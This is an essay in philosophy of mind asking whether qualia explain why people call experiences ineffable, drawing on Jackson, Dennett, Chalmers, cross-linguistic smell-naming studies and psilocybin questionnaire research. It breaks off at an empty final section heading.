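# Can qualia explain why people call their experiences ineffable?

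## What are qualia, and what does it mean to call an experience ineffable?

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks, how coffee smells or how a headache feels. "Ineffable" means impossible to put into words. People often say of their experiences "I can't describe it" or "you had to be there", and many philosophers have held that qualia are ineffable by nature. If so, people may say they cannot describe their experiences because experiences consist of qualia, which nobody can describe. Whether this explanation works depends a good deal on what "qualia" and "ineffable" mean, and philosophers have used both words in several ways.

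### Definitions of qualia

Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "quale" into philosophy in 1866, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*. The modern use began in 1929 with C. I. Lewis, who was writing about sense data, the inner items that some philosophers then thought people directly perceive in all perception. For Lewis, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, qualia were properties of sense data, and later writers broadened the term to cover properties of experience in general. Lewis thought a person could recognise a quale from one experience to the next and could not be mistaken about it. According to *Experience and Structure*, a history of the problem of consciousness, the division between private contents that nobody can express and an objective world that public language can express goes back to Lewis and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

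Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) defines qualia without mentioning sense data. It describes them as features of bodily sensations especially, but also of some perceptual experiences, "which no amount of purely physical information includes". Physical information here covers physics, chemistry and biology, as well as the functional role of a brain state, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Jackson held that someone could tell him all of this about a living brain and still leave out the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches and the smell of a rose. This definition does not include the claim that qualia are beyond words.

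The best-known statement that they are comes from an opponent. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, collected four properties that the philosophical tradition ascribes to qualia:

- ineffable: no speaker, however eloquent, can tell a listener exactly how something looks or tastes to the speaker at that moment;
- intrinsic: a quale is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, which seems to imply that it is simple and that nobody can analyse it into parts;
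- private: nobody can compare one person's qualia with another's, because any outward test would miss them;
- directly apprehensible: the person who has the experience is aware of its qualia immediately.

Dennett drew up the list to argue that nothing has these properties. He did not deny that people have conscious experiences, or that those experiences have properties of some sort. To illustrate what he did deny, he imagined a machine that analyses a wine and prints tasting notes more accurate and consistent than any human taster's. Anyone who feels that the machine would still lack the taste as a drinker enjoys it believes in the kind of qualia Dennett rejects.

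Many philosophers use the word "qualia" without accepting all four properties. Dennett expected them to object that he was attacking a straw man, and he quoted a milder definition from Sydney Shoemaker, on which qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another as they do. Dennett suspected that the word "phenomenal" would lead back to the old list. *Is there anything it is like to be a bat* quotes Ned Block and John Searle, who define qualia by what it is like to have a mental state, or by its "qualitative feel", without mentioning ineffability or privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four uses of the word. The broadest covers whatever a person finds on attending to what an experience is like, and the narrowest is close to Dennett's. A philosopher who says there are no qualia may therefore be rejecting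 only the narrow kind.

Even those who list the properties of qualia disagree about them. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) gives five hallmarks of qualia, including ineffability, privacy and having effects. Jackson (1982) defended the possibility that qualia have no effects on the physical world. Gibbons (2005) argued in *Qualia* that nobody is justified in attributing the usual properties to qualia.

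The broad definition is better for a question about ineffability because it leaves open whether qualia can be described. If "qualia" simply means the felt qualities of experience, the claim that no one can describe them needs its own argument, whereas the narrow definition includes that claim from the start.

### Four senses of "ineffable"

Lumen Learning's *Qualia and Raw Feels*, an introductory textbook, gives the examples of explaining what red looks like to someone who is blind and what tuna tastes like to a lifelong vegetarian. In both cases, the experience is not teachable to those who have not had it. According to *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024), words can point to concepts that a listener already holds, but they cannot create a new category of experience in the listener's mind. Jackson's paper describes a man called Fred, who always sorts ripe tomatoes into the same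 two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. To him they are as different as yellow and blue. He has named them "red1" and "red2" and has tried to teach his friends the difference, but they cannot learn from his words how the colours look.

The notes of a musical scale raise a different difficulty. Most people can hear that *do* sounds different from *re*, but even two friends who have both known the scale since childhood may be unable to say what the difference is, because the sound of each note seems to have no parts to describe. With the tuna, a diner can describe the salt, the oil and the texture, and the vegetarian will still not know the taste. Dennett reported the apparent simplicity of qualia as the traditional reason for calling them ineffable, because if they are "simple" or "homogeneous", a speaker has nothing to describe. He did not accept that they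 are simple. In a later discussion, *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, which is the source of the scale example, he maintains that these seemingly simple qualities are highly structured properties of what goes on in the brain.

Other experiences seem to have too many parts to describe. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (2025), the essayist Scott Alexander guesses that it would take a novella to describe a rose well enough for a reader to draw it as faithfully as someone who had seen it, down to the number and angle of the petals and the bend of the stem. The sight of the rose is *too detailed for words*, at least for the number of words anyone is willing to use. The same is true of fine shades of colour, although a novella would not help with them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person looking at a rose of a shade labelled red-17 knows perfectly well what the colour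 looks like. If they are later shown red-17 and red-18, they cannot reliably say which matches the rose, because they do not remember the shade precisely enough. (Lewis required that people be able to recognise a quale when it recurs, so it is unclear whether he would have counted red-17 as one.) *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) attributes the whole feeling of ineffability to this general kind of loss, which occurs when a speaker compresses a rich experience into a few words.

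People also call an experience ineffable when it is *overwhelming*, meaning too intense or too important for any description to seem adequate. A parent holding a newborn child for the first time may say that there are no words for it, even though the parent could describe the baby's weight, colour and the noise it was making, and many of the people listening have had children of their own. Mystics say similar things about visions, and Christian writers as early as Tertullian called God ineffable on the related ground that he is too great for human language.

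One experience can be ineffable in more than one sense. The smell of coffee is hard to convey to someone who has never smelled it, seems to be a single quality, and probably has finer variations than anyone has words for. But an explanation that fits one sense can fail for another. Poor memory for exact shades would explain why red-17 is ineffable, but not why a blind person cannot learn from conversation what red looks like. Lack of experience explains the vegetarian's trouble with tuna, but not why the two friends are stuck on *do* and *re*, since they have the relevant experience.

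### Mary, zombies and the hard problem

Arguments about qualia often refer to a thought experiment from Jackson's 1982 paper. Mary, a brilliant scientist, is confined to a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something at that moment. If so, she knew every physical fact without knowing everything, and physicalism, which he took to be the thesis that all correct information is physical information, is false. Physicalists have several replies, and Jackson himself later wrote in *Postscript on Qualia* that he had come to think the argument fails.

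A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Tye pictures himself on a beach, drinking wine and watching the waves. His zombie twin behaves in exactly the same way, but there is nothing it is like for the twin to do so. Those who use the example say that people can imagine zombies without contradiction and that zombies are therefore possible in some wide sense, though they do not normally suggest that the laws of nature permit them. If zombies are possible in that sense, the physical facts do not settle the facts about experience. The twin would also say that it could not describe the wine, and philosophers disagree about what this shows.

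The question of why physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience is usually called the hard problem of consciousness, a name David Chalmers gave it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining functions, such as how the brain discriminates between stimuli, combines information from different sources or produces a verbal report. Scientists can solve these by finding the mechanism that performs the function, though Chalmers thought the details might take a century or two. Even if they found every mechanism, he argued, one could still ask why the processing does not go on "in the dark", without experience.

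### The property and the report

Chalmers counts explaining verbal reports among the easy problems of consciousness. This bears directly on ineffability, because the word covers two things that are easily confused. One is the property an experience would have if nobody could put it into words. The other is an ineffability report, a person's statement or judgement that an experience has this property.

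An experience can be ineffable without anyone reporting that it is, and people can call an experience ineffable when it isn't. A dog's experience of a smell may be beyond description, but the dog can't tell us so. A tired or tongue-tied person may call a meal indescribable when a restaurant critic could describe it quite well. Even when a report is true, its truth isn't enough to explain why someone made it. If someone truthfully says "It's raining", a full explanation also has to cover how they detected the rain, perhaps by feeling it on their skin or glancing at the window, and how their brain then produced the speech.

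Calling an experience ineffable is a behaviour, and that behaviour is what an explanation has to account for. In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary learns in her room exactly how light from the sky, by way of the retina and the nervous system, makes the vocal cords contract and the lungs expel air so that a person says "The sky is blue". She could presumably learn in the same way how a person comes to say "I can't describe that blue".

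In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) turned reports like this into a general research question. The meta-problem is to explain why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. Strictly speaking, it is an easy problem, since it concerns behaviour, and Chalmers recommends it both to people who believe in consciousness and to people who think it is an illusion. He considers verbal reports the most objective data, but a rather superficial expression of something underneath, so he concentrates on people's dispositions to make the reports and the judgements that go with them. The same choice makes sense for ineffability, since a person can judge that a smell defies description without saying so.

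Reports of ineffability overlap with the statements Chalmers has in mind, but they are not quite the same. He treats as central the intuitions that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is non-physical or fundamental, that it gives a person special knowledge (as with Mary), and that beings like zombies are conceivable. Someone who says that coffee is impossible to describe need not believe any of this. These intuitions may not be universal, either. *No Problem* (2019) disputes the "we" in "why we think there is a problem", citing earlier experiments and a new cross-cultural study as evidence that the concept of consciousness behind the problem is not widespread.

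### The pure-qualia account

The simple explanation at the start can now be stated more exactly. Call it the pure-qualia account. It makes three claims:

1. Experiences have qualia.
2. Qualia are ineffable by nature.
3. The brain detects this, and that is why people say that their experiences are ineffable.

No school of philosophy goes by this name, and writers who accept part of the account often don't accept all of it. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* asserts the first two claims, that experience has qualitative properties and that these consist in its ineffable character. The third is harder to find in print. Alexander attributes a similar premise to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and disputes it. The premise is that people would be extraordinarily unlikely to talk about qualia at such length if they did not have any, but it doesn't explain how qualia lead to the talk. Jackson firmly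 believed in qualia in 1982, but he could not have accepted the third claim, because he was defending the view that qualia have no effect on the brain, and a brain cannot detect something that has no effect on it.

The first two claims are about what experiences are like, and only the third is about how people come to say what they do about them. The question is whether the three claims together explain why people call their experiences ineffable, in any or all of the four senses, or whether the explanation lies elsewhere, such as in the limits of memory and language or the way people form judgements about their own minds.

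## What do people find hard to put into words?

Philosophers who discuss ineffable experiences mostly draw on their own, and often use the redness of red as an example. Evidence about what other people find hard to describe comes mainly from linguists and psychologists. Linguists have asked speakers of many languages to name colours, smells and tastes, and psychologists have given people the drug psilocybin and asked them to fill in a questionnaire afterwards.

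### Easy and hard senses

In English, colours seem easier to describe than sounds, sounds easier than tastes, and tastes easier than smells. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, based this ranking on introspection and on English thesauruses, which devote much more space to colour than to smell. They saw differences within a single sense too. The shape of a vase is easier to describe than your grandmother's face, and textures seem easier than pains. But they warned that speakers of other languages might rank the senses quite differently.

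They also distinguished two degrees of ineffability. A sensation is weakly ineffable if one language has no expression for it but another does. It is strongly ineffable if no language can express it or, on a milder version, if no existing language does. Blue is weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea with no clear colour words beyond white, red and black. To convey that something is blue, a speaker might say its surface looks like the shallow sea over sand. The listener then has to guess how shallow the sea is, and whether the speaker means the colour or the texture.

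If qualia are ineffable by nature, as the pure-qualia account holds, they ought to be strongly ineffable. Some philosophers doubt that anything is strongly ineffable. John Searle held that whatever a person can think, they can in principle say, because speakers can always add words to a language. Levinson and Majid pointed out that adding words for qualia is difficult, because people can share a word only if they all have some access, direct or indirect, to what it refers to, and qualia are private by definition. They thought people could at best use words for pains and emotions according to how they themselves would feel or act in similar circumstances.

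### Agreement in twenty languages

In 2014, the claim that some senses are harder to describe than others rested largely on evidence from English. *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (Majid, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) reports a later study of 313 users of 20 languages, including three unrelated sign languages. Fieldworkers showed them 80 colour chips and a booklet of simple shapes, played them 20 sounds, and had them feel 10 textures, sample five basic tastes and sniff common smells such as onion and smoke. For each item they asked a question such as "What colour is this?" or "What smell is this?" Where a language had no general word for colour, they asked something like "How has it been dyed?" The deaf signers skipped the sounds, and speakers of Mian and Semai refused the tastes, mainly because they feared witchcraft.

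The researchers scored each item for "codability", meaning how far speakers of the same language agreed on what to call it. They used Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. If N is the total number of answers, and n is the number of people who gave a particular answer, the index is

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all the different answers. In an example that Majid gave in Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes*, nine people look at a shade of green. Seven call it "green", one says "teal" and one says "moss-colored". "Green" contributes 7 × 6 = 42 to the sum, and the other two answers contribute 1 × 0 = 0 each. Dividing 42 by 9 × 8 = 72 gives 0.58, which is the chance that two of the nine answers, picked at random, are the same. If all nine people had said "green", the index would have been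 1, and if everyone had said something different it would have been 0. The researchers compared only the main word of each answer, so "light moss green" would have counted as "green".

English speakers roughly followed the traditional ranking, with high agreement on colours, shapes and sounds and low agreement on textures, tastes and smells, but the 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses. In Malay, shapes scored highest and smells lowest, whereas in Umpila, an Australian language, smells scored highest and shapes lowest. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed completely on what to call each taste, while users of British Sign Language struggled with tastes. Averaged over all the languages, colour and taste scored highest and smell lowest.

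Some of the variation correlated with how people live. Majid and colleagues found that agreement about sounds averaged 0.27 in communities with specialist musicians and 0.11 in those without. For shapes, it averaged 0.51 in communities that make patterned pottery and 0.2 elsewhere. For smells, it was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else, but the Umpila were the only hunter-gatherers in the sample. With 20 languages and many possible influences, these correlations suggest causes to investigate but don't establish them. The finding that the ranking varies is much more secure, since it rests on over 44,000 descriptions.

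Agreeing on a name is only part of describing an experience. English speakers name colours with ease, yet red is the standard example of a quality that nobody can describe. A score of 1 for a red chip would mean that everyone gave it the same label, but the label still wouldn't help a listener blind from birth understand what red looks like. Naming studies are therefore better evidence of whether people can find a suitable word than of whether that word can convey the experience to someone who has never had it.

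### Smell among the Jahai

Smells were hard to describe in most of the 20 languages, as one might expect if they were ineffable by nature. Scholars had long thought they were. Hans Henning, a German specialist on smell, wrote in 1916 that anyone can pick out the whiteness that jasmine, camphor and milk have in common, but that no one can pick out a common smell in the same way. English speakers do seem to lack smell words that work like "white". They say that something smells like a banana, which names a source, or that it stinks, which expresses dislike. They correctly name only about half of the everyday smells they are given, such as coffee or peanut butter. Majid and Burenhult (2014) remarked in *Odors are expressible in language* that anyone who named visible objects this badly would be sent for medical help.

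The Jahai, a group of hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforest of the Malay Peninsula, have about a dozen words for kinds of smell. One covers petrol, smoke, bat droppings and some species of millipede. Another is for a bloody smell that attracts tigers, such as that of squirrel blood or crushed head lice. Majid and Burenhult asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name the same 12 smells and 80 colour chips. The Americans agreed far less about the smells than about the colours, and their descriptions averaged 66 letters for smells and 14 for colours. One American, given cinnamon, said he couldn't get the word and eventually settled on Big Red, a brand of chewing gum. The Jahai agreed about smells as well as they did about colours, and their answers averaged about five letters for both. The smells were all familiar to Americans, but many were unfamiliar to the Jahai,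 so any advantage from familiarity would have gone to the Americans.

The Jahai scored equally on colours and smells partly because they named colours less consistently than the Americans did. They also scored higher than the Americans on smells.

Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, repeated the comparison with 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers, using 37 smells that were each made of a single kind of molecule so that no familiar object would easily come to mind. The Jahai gave 22 different answers, while the Dutch gave 707. The Jahai took about two seconds on average to start speaking, and the Dutch took more than 13. The Dutch answers included "house that isn't aired" and an account of riding a bicycle past a garbage truck. One participant called a smell cinnamon-like and then said that they could not say exactly what it was. That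 is an ineffability report, or close to one. The Jahai hardly ever said anything similar, and in 1,110 opportunities to name a smell, they failed to offer a description only once.

The two groups may have had much the same initial reaction to the smells. The researchers filmed the sessions and analysed the facial movements that began within two seconds of a smell reaching the participant's nose. Smells that made the Jahai wrinkle their noses or lower their brows tended to do the same to the Dutch. The correlations were modest, at most 0.52, and a wrinkled nose shows little beyond dislike. Still, the results give no evidence that the Dutch struggled to describe the smells because they experienced them quite differently.

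This is limited evidence about whether smells are describable. The researchers chose the 37 smells partly to suit the Jahai vocabulary, and all the Dutch participants had been to high school, while more than half of the Jahai had no schooling. A more basic problem is that people with a small set of broad words will agree more easily. If a Jahai speaker uses the word for petrol, smoke and bat droppings, the listener can't tell which of them the speaker has smelled, whereas "lemon" is more specific when it is right. A better test of how much a description conveys would be to have one person describe a smell and another pick it out from a selection. Levinson and Majid recommended experiments of this kind for all the senses. Talking about smells may help even people who are bad at it. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception* reports that pairs of people gain from working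 together on smells, despite their limited vocabulary.

Having words for smells isn't enough to make them easy to name. Majid and Kruspe (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherer Olfaction Is Special*, compared two more peoples of the Malay Peninsula: the Semaq Beri, who are hunter-gatherers, and the Semelai, who grow rice and collect forest products to trade. They live in the same rainforest and speak closely related languages, both with a special vocabulary for smells. The Semaq Beri named smells as consistently as colours. The Semelai did much worse on smells than on colours, and like English speakers, they mostly described a smell by its source, such as a banana. Practice is the more obvious explanation. The Semelai have a taboo on saying their smell words in the forest, while the Semaq Beri use theirs whatever they are doing. Smell matters so much to the Semaq Beri that they consider it incest for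 a brother and sister to sit too close together and let their personal odours mix. Genetic differences might also play a part, but nobody has studied the relevant genes in these groups.

So the difficulty English and Dutch speakers have with smells is largely weak ineffability. Smells are not inherently beyond words in Henning's sense, because the Jahai do what he said no one could. None of these experiments tested whether a Jahai speaker could tell someone with no sense of smell what petrol smells like.

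### Mystical experiences

People who call a vision ineffable usually have a name for it. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, made ineffability the first of his four marks of a mystical state in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He wrote that people who have had such a state say at once that it defies expression. He compared mystical states to feelings, since one must have a musical ear to know the value of a symphony and must have been in love to understand a lover. So he called them ineffable because they cannot be taught to people who have not had them, although many of the people he quoted also found them overwhelming. Though unable to describe what had happened, they wrote about it at length, and James filled his lectures on mysticism with extracts.

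Researchers now measure ineffability with the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, mostly in studies of psychedelic drugs. The questionnaire dates back to the 1960s, and three of the 30 items in its current version concern ineffability. *Lasting increases in trait mindfulness after psilocybin* quotes one about feeling that you "could not do justice to your experience" by putting it into words. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* quotes another, the "sense that the experience cannot be described adequately in words". People who agree with these items are saying that words are inadequate, which is a weaker complaint than having nothing to say.

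Barrett, Johnson and Griffiths (2015), in *Validation of the revised Mystical Experience Questionnaire in experimental sessions with psilocybin*, checked this version against the answers of 184 people who had taken moderate to high doses in five laboratory studies. Participants rated each item from 0 ("none; not at all") to 5 ("extreme", defined as more than ever before in their lives). Its four scales cover mystical feelings (such as unity and sacredness), positive mood, transcendence of time and space, and ineffability. A session qualifies as a "complete mystical experience" if it scores at least 60% of the maximum on every scale, which is 9 out of 15 points for ineffability.

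People can score higher for ineffability than for more obviously mystical feelings. In *Moderating factors in psilocybin-assisted treatment affecting mood and personality*, participants averaged 70% of the maximum score for ineffability, 63% for positive mood and for transcendence, and 56% for mystical feelings. It seems that many people come away from psilocybin thinking that words are inadequate without feeling as strongly that they were at one with the universe. But this was an open-label study, in which everyone knew what they were taking, and individual scores varied widely.

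It is not clear how closely the feeling of ineffability follows the dose of psilocybin. *Dose–response relationships of psilocybin-induced subjective experiences in humans* pooled the results of many studies and found that scores on most questionnaire scales go up with the dose. *Longitudinal neural and psychological changes following psilocybin under compassion imagery priming* compared a high dose with a low one and found differences on only four of 20 measures, which did not include ineffability.

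The questionnaire behind these scores treats ineffability as part of what makes an experience mystical, so a person who felt united with all things but could describe the feeling well would not count as having had a complete mystical experience. No one can therefore cite complete mystical experiences as evidence that mystical experiences are ineffable. The participants were also responding to a statement someone else had written, and they might never have said the same thing unprompted. The results may not carry over to visions that people have without drugs, either. *Autonomic indicators of self-transcendence* mentions a study in which the questionnaire's division into four scales did not fit reports of mystical experiences unrelated to psychedelics.

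### Do ordinary people believe in indescribable qualities?

Someone who says "I can't describe it" may have no view about whether experiences have special qualities. Several experiments suggest that philosophers' idea of these qualities is not part of common sense.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) described a simple robot to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. In one story the robot picked out a red object, and in another it received an electric shock. The philosophers tended to say that it neither saw red nor felt pain, while the others tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. If the non-philosophers had thought of seeing red as having an inner quality, as philosophers do, they should have doubted that a simple machine could do it. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not treat seeing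 colours and feeling pain as the same kind of thing, and suggested that they care more about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. *No Problem*, the cross-cultural study mentioned earlier, came to a similar conclusion about the concept of consciousness.

One objection is that "see" is ambiguous. People say that an automatic door sees them coming when they mean only that it detects them. Someone who said that the robot saw red may have meant only that it detected red, in which case we can't learn from the answer how they think of their own experience of red. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, had also found that people readily say that a corporation intends or wants something but are reluctant to say that it feels joy. This suggests that people without philosophical training do distinguish feelings from other mental states, even if they don't draw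 the line exactly where philosophers do.

In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked people which psychological phenomena science could never fully explain. People were more likely to name phenomena known through introspection, such as feeling empathy, than ones like reaching for an object. This gives some support to the view that ordinary people see the inner side of the mind as special. Their answers also depended on whether a phenomenon seems to set humans apart and whether it involves conscious will, among other things. People considered acting immorally harder for science to explain than having a headache, although a headache, unlike acting immorally, is a standard example of an experience with qualia. In *Do People Think Consciousness Poses a Hard Problem?*, Rodrigo Díaz (2021) concluded that the intuition that it does is not widespread.

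None of these studies asked people whether they could describe what red looks like to them, so they are at best indirect evidence about ineffability. The critics may well be right that philosophers largely created the hard problem and the idea of a private quality behind every sensation, but philosophers did not create the reports. The Dutch participant who could not say what the cinnamon-like smell was had only been asked to name it, as had the American who settled on chewing gum.

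Any explanation of these reports has to account for how much they vary. English speakers have more trouble describing smells than colours, Jahai speakers do not, and the Semelai have trouble with smells despite having the vocabulary. Training also matters, since perfumers describe smells better than most people. After psilocybin, people complain that words are inadequate, which is different from being unable to think of one. Those who believe that qualia are ineffable by nature can reply that the Jahai have only found labels for their smells, and that what petrol smells like is as indescribable for them as for the Dutch. If they are right, something other than the ineffability of qualia must explain why the Dutch were so much more often at a loss for words.

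## How would qualia explain the reports?

Someone opens a jar of coffee, sniffs, and says "I can't describe it". On the pure-qualia account, this happens in five steps:

1. Molecules from the coffee reach receptors in the person's nose.
2. The receptors send signals to the brain, which enters a certain state.
3. That state has, or gives rise to, a quale: the smell of coffee as the person experiences it.
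4. Something in the brain detects the quale.
5. The person tries to describe what they have detected, fails because qualia are ineffable, and says so.

Any theory of smell will include the receptors, the signals and the speech. The pure-qualia account adds the quale and its detection, so these have to do the explaining. (Critics say that blaming the failure on the ineffability of qualia assumes what the account should explain.)

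A detector, as the term is used here, is anything whose state reliably varies with the presence of some property, whether or not it can describe that property. A smoke alarm, for example, detects smoke but can only beep in response. So it is not contradictory to suppose that the brain detects qualities nobody can describe.

Defenders of the qualia explanation do better to say that the brain detects the quale than that it detects the quale's ineffability. They can then say that the person searches for words and finds none that fit. If a smell is ineffable, no possible description captures it, and it is hard to see how part of the brain could establish that by responding to a single sniff.

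Brent Allsop, an American technologist, comes close to defending the whole sequence. In *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities* (2023), he imagines a device between the retina and the optic nerve that turns the signal for red into the signal for green. A ripe strawberry would then seem green, although neither the fruit nor the light reaching the retina had changed. He concludes that redness, as distinct from red light, is a quality of a person's knowledge of the strawberry, and therefore of something in the brain. He also thinks this quality causes that thing in the brain to behave as it does. His deliberately simple example is glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. If glutamate had the quality of redness, nobody could experience redness without it, so a single exception would refute the idea.

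A description of glutamate would not tell a reader what redness is like. Allsop argues that the reader also needs a kind of dictionary that links the description to an example of redness they have experienced. He thinks science could supply one, and people could then say things like "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red." More ambitiously, engineers might connect two people's brains, as the corpus callosum connects the two halves of one brain, so that each person experienced the other's colours directly. He calls this "effing the ineffable". But these methods label an experience or reproduce it in someone else, which is not the same as describing it, so someone who thinks qualia are ineffable by nature could accept that they would work.

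### The argument that brains detect qualia

A person's awareness of redness is the initial cause of their reporting it, according to Allsop, in *Detecting Qualia*, an undated talk, and that makes it "by definition a detection process". This is too quick for anyone who doubts that qualia cause reports. A slower argument starts from the reports themselves:

1. People talk about their qualia.
2. What they say is largely accurate.
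3. The accuracy is not luck.
4. Talk about something can be accurate without luck only if whatever produces the talk is sensitive to that thing.
5. The brain produces the talk.

It follows that something in the brain is sensitive to qualia. Similarly, if a car's fuel gauge has matched the fuel level for years, the driver can infer that something connects the gauge to the tank, even without knowing how. A gauge stuck at half full would match the level only occasionally, by luck.

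Illusionists, who think that qualia only seem to exist, deny that the reports are accurate. They can add that many of the reports aren't about qualia, and the experiments on what ordinary people believe give them some support. Dennett wanted to shift the burden of proof to anyone who appeals to private, subjective properties. If he is right, a defender of qualia cannot simply assume that what people say about their qualia is true.

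Epiphenomenalists, who think as Jackson did in 1982 that qualia have no effect on the brain, accept that what people say about qualia is accurate but deny that it has to be sensitive to qualia to be accurate. According to a 2015 post on the blog Conscious Entities, qualia don't cause anything people say about them. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why what people say is accurate at all. Some philosophers would appeal to acquaintance, a direct awareness of experience that is said to justify beliefs about it without any causal chain. Acquaintance might explain why a person is entitled to believe that they have a headache, but not why they say "ouch".

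The word "sensitive" is also ambiguous. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a coming storm, and not by luck, but the storm doesn't move the needle. Changes in air pressure cause both the storm and the needle's movement. Similarly, if one brain state produces both a quale and a report, the report will be a reliable sign of the quale, and the brain will count as a detector of qualia in the sense defined above. But the quale won't be the reason the person spoke. So even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that reports and qualia go together. The pure-qualia account needs the stronger claim that people make the reports because of the qualia.

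Michael Edward Johnson described an arrangement much like the barometer in *Principia Qualia* (2016). He thinks that brains evolved to report their own computational states fairly accurately, because people benefited from coordinating those states with one another. These states are activity at the level of the connections between neurons. He thinks qualia come from the brain's microphysical state, which is what its particles are doing. The two kinds of state vary together closely in human brains, so a report of one is usually a good guide to the other. He wouldn't expect reports to match qualia where accuracy brought no advantage. He also thinks that a software copy of a brain would probably have very different qualia, even if it made the same reports.

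Johnson believes in qualia, but he thinks their apparent power to cause actions is an illusion. If he is right, a person says "I can't describe it" because of the brain's computational state, and the statement is true of the quale only because that state and the quale normally occur together. In an online discussion of the book, a critic asked how anyone could check this, and imagined a helmet with a button that changes the wearer's qualia but not the wearer's reports. One onlooker says the reports matched the qualia until the button was pressed, while another says they match only now. The wearer insists nothing has changed. Since all the ordinary evidence about people's qualia comes from their reports, it is hard to see what could show who is right.

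### Recognising a state by how it feels

Someone who wakes up with a headache can tell at once that it is a headache, without knowing what caused it or waiting to see what it makes them do. The obvious explanation is that they recognise it by how it feels. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this kind of explanation as a contribution to scientific psychology in *Consciousness, folk psychology, and cognitive science* (1993). He argued that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, plays a significant role in how people classify their own mental states. He applied the idea widely because he thought even beliefs typically come with qualia.

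Classifying a state produces a label, such as "headache" or "itch", not a complaint that words fail. Still, Goldman's proposal suggests how a person might detect a quale and have nothing to say about it. A person can recognise a friend's voice on the phone immediately without being able to say what is distinctive about it. If people recognise headaches the same way, they will have a name for what they feel but little to add when asked to describe it. The comparison also shows a weakness in this explanation. A phonetician could describe much of the structure of a voice, so people can be unable to describe something they recognise even when it isn't ineffable by nature.

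Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich objected in *Reading One's Own Mind* that Goldman's account of this recognition is under-described and open to two importantly different interpretations. Chalmers (1993) raised a more radical objection in *Self-Ascription Without Qualia*. Goldman had argued that a being could conceivably work just as people do and have no qualia. Chalmers replied that one can then also conceive of "Zombie Dave", a physical replica of himself without qualia. Zombie Dave will say that he thinks Bob Dylan makes good music, and he will also say, wrongly, that he has qualia. Qualia can't explain why he says these things, so some other mechanism must, and the same mechanism is at work in the real Chalmers because the two are physically identical. Chalmers concluded that qualia are "a red herring" in explaining how people ascribe mental states to themselves.

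He thought Goldman's only reply was to deny that Zombie Dave is conceivable, which would mean giving up the claim that qualia are more than functional organisation. Another possible reply is that qualia are physical properties of the brain. A mechanism that depends on those properties would then depend on qualia, even if people can conceive of the brain without qualia, much as someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen.

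### Are qualia in the brain?

The coloured-brain thesis holds that qualia are physical properties of the brain. Pessoa (2019), in *How to Measure a Quale*, defends a version on which the greenness a person experiences when looking at an avocado is a real physical and chemical quality somewhere in their head. A surgeon wouldn't see green there, because brain tissue doesn't reflect light as an avocado does. Pessoa suggests that the brain contains a "sensorium", a sort of inner screen, and that each point on the screen takes on a colour when a certain pattern of electrical spikes arrives from other neurons. If the screen holds about as much detail per unit of area as the retina, it might cover about 10 square centimetres.

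Pessoa thinks that scientists could in principle record every spike that reaches the screen, but that the recording would not contain the colour, just as a computer model of a hurricane isn't wet. To "measure" the quale, they would have to feed the same spikes into the same kind of tissue, most likely in another person's brain. That person would have roughly the same experience. So Pessoa, like Allsop, thinks an experience can be reproduced in someone else even though no description captures it.

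He tests the idea with a machine Dennett imagined, which feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. Suppose Chloe sees grass as red and Dan sees it as green. If they have the same tissue but different spikes, Dan will see red grass when the machine sends him Chloe's spikes. If they have the same spikes but different tissue, he will see green grass as usual and will not know that her experience differs from his.

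If Chloe learned her colour words in the normal way, she presumably calls grass "green", as Dan does, even though their qualia differ. She might still notice if her own tissue changed overnight, depending on how the rest of her brain responds to the screen. Pessoa has not explained how the "core ego" becomes aware of the scene, which he calls an open problem, so he has proposed where qualia are located but not how the brain detects them.

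Some critics think nothing could detect qualia. Musacchio (2012) argued that the brain comes last in the sensory chain and must therefore be insensitive to itself, because if it needed a further sense to perceive its own states, that sense would need another, and so on without end. Amie Thomasson mentions a related objection from Fred Dretske, that an inner perception of experiences would have no distinctive qualia of its own. Seeing a lemon has a felt quality, but noticing that you are seeing a lemon doesn't seem to add another. These are good objections to an inner spectator who looks at qualia as a person looks at a lemon, but they don't count against a mechanism that merely responds to qualia, since it needs neither a spectator nor an experience of its own.

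### Detecting the qualities of outside things

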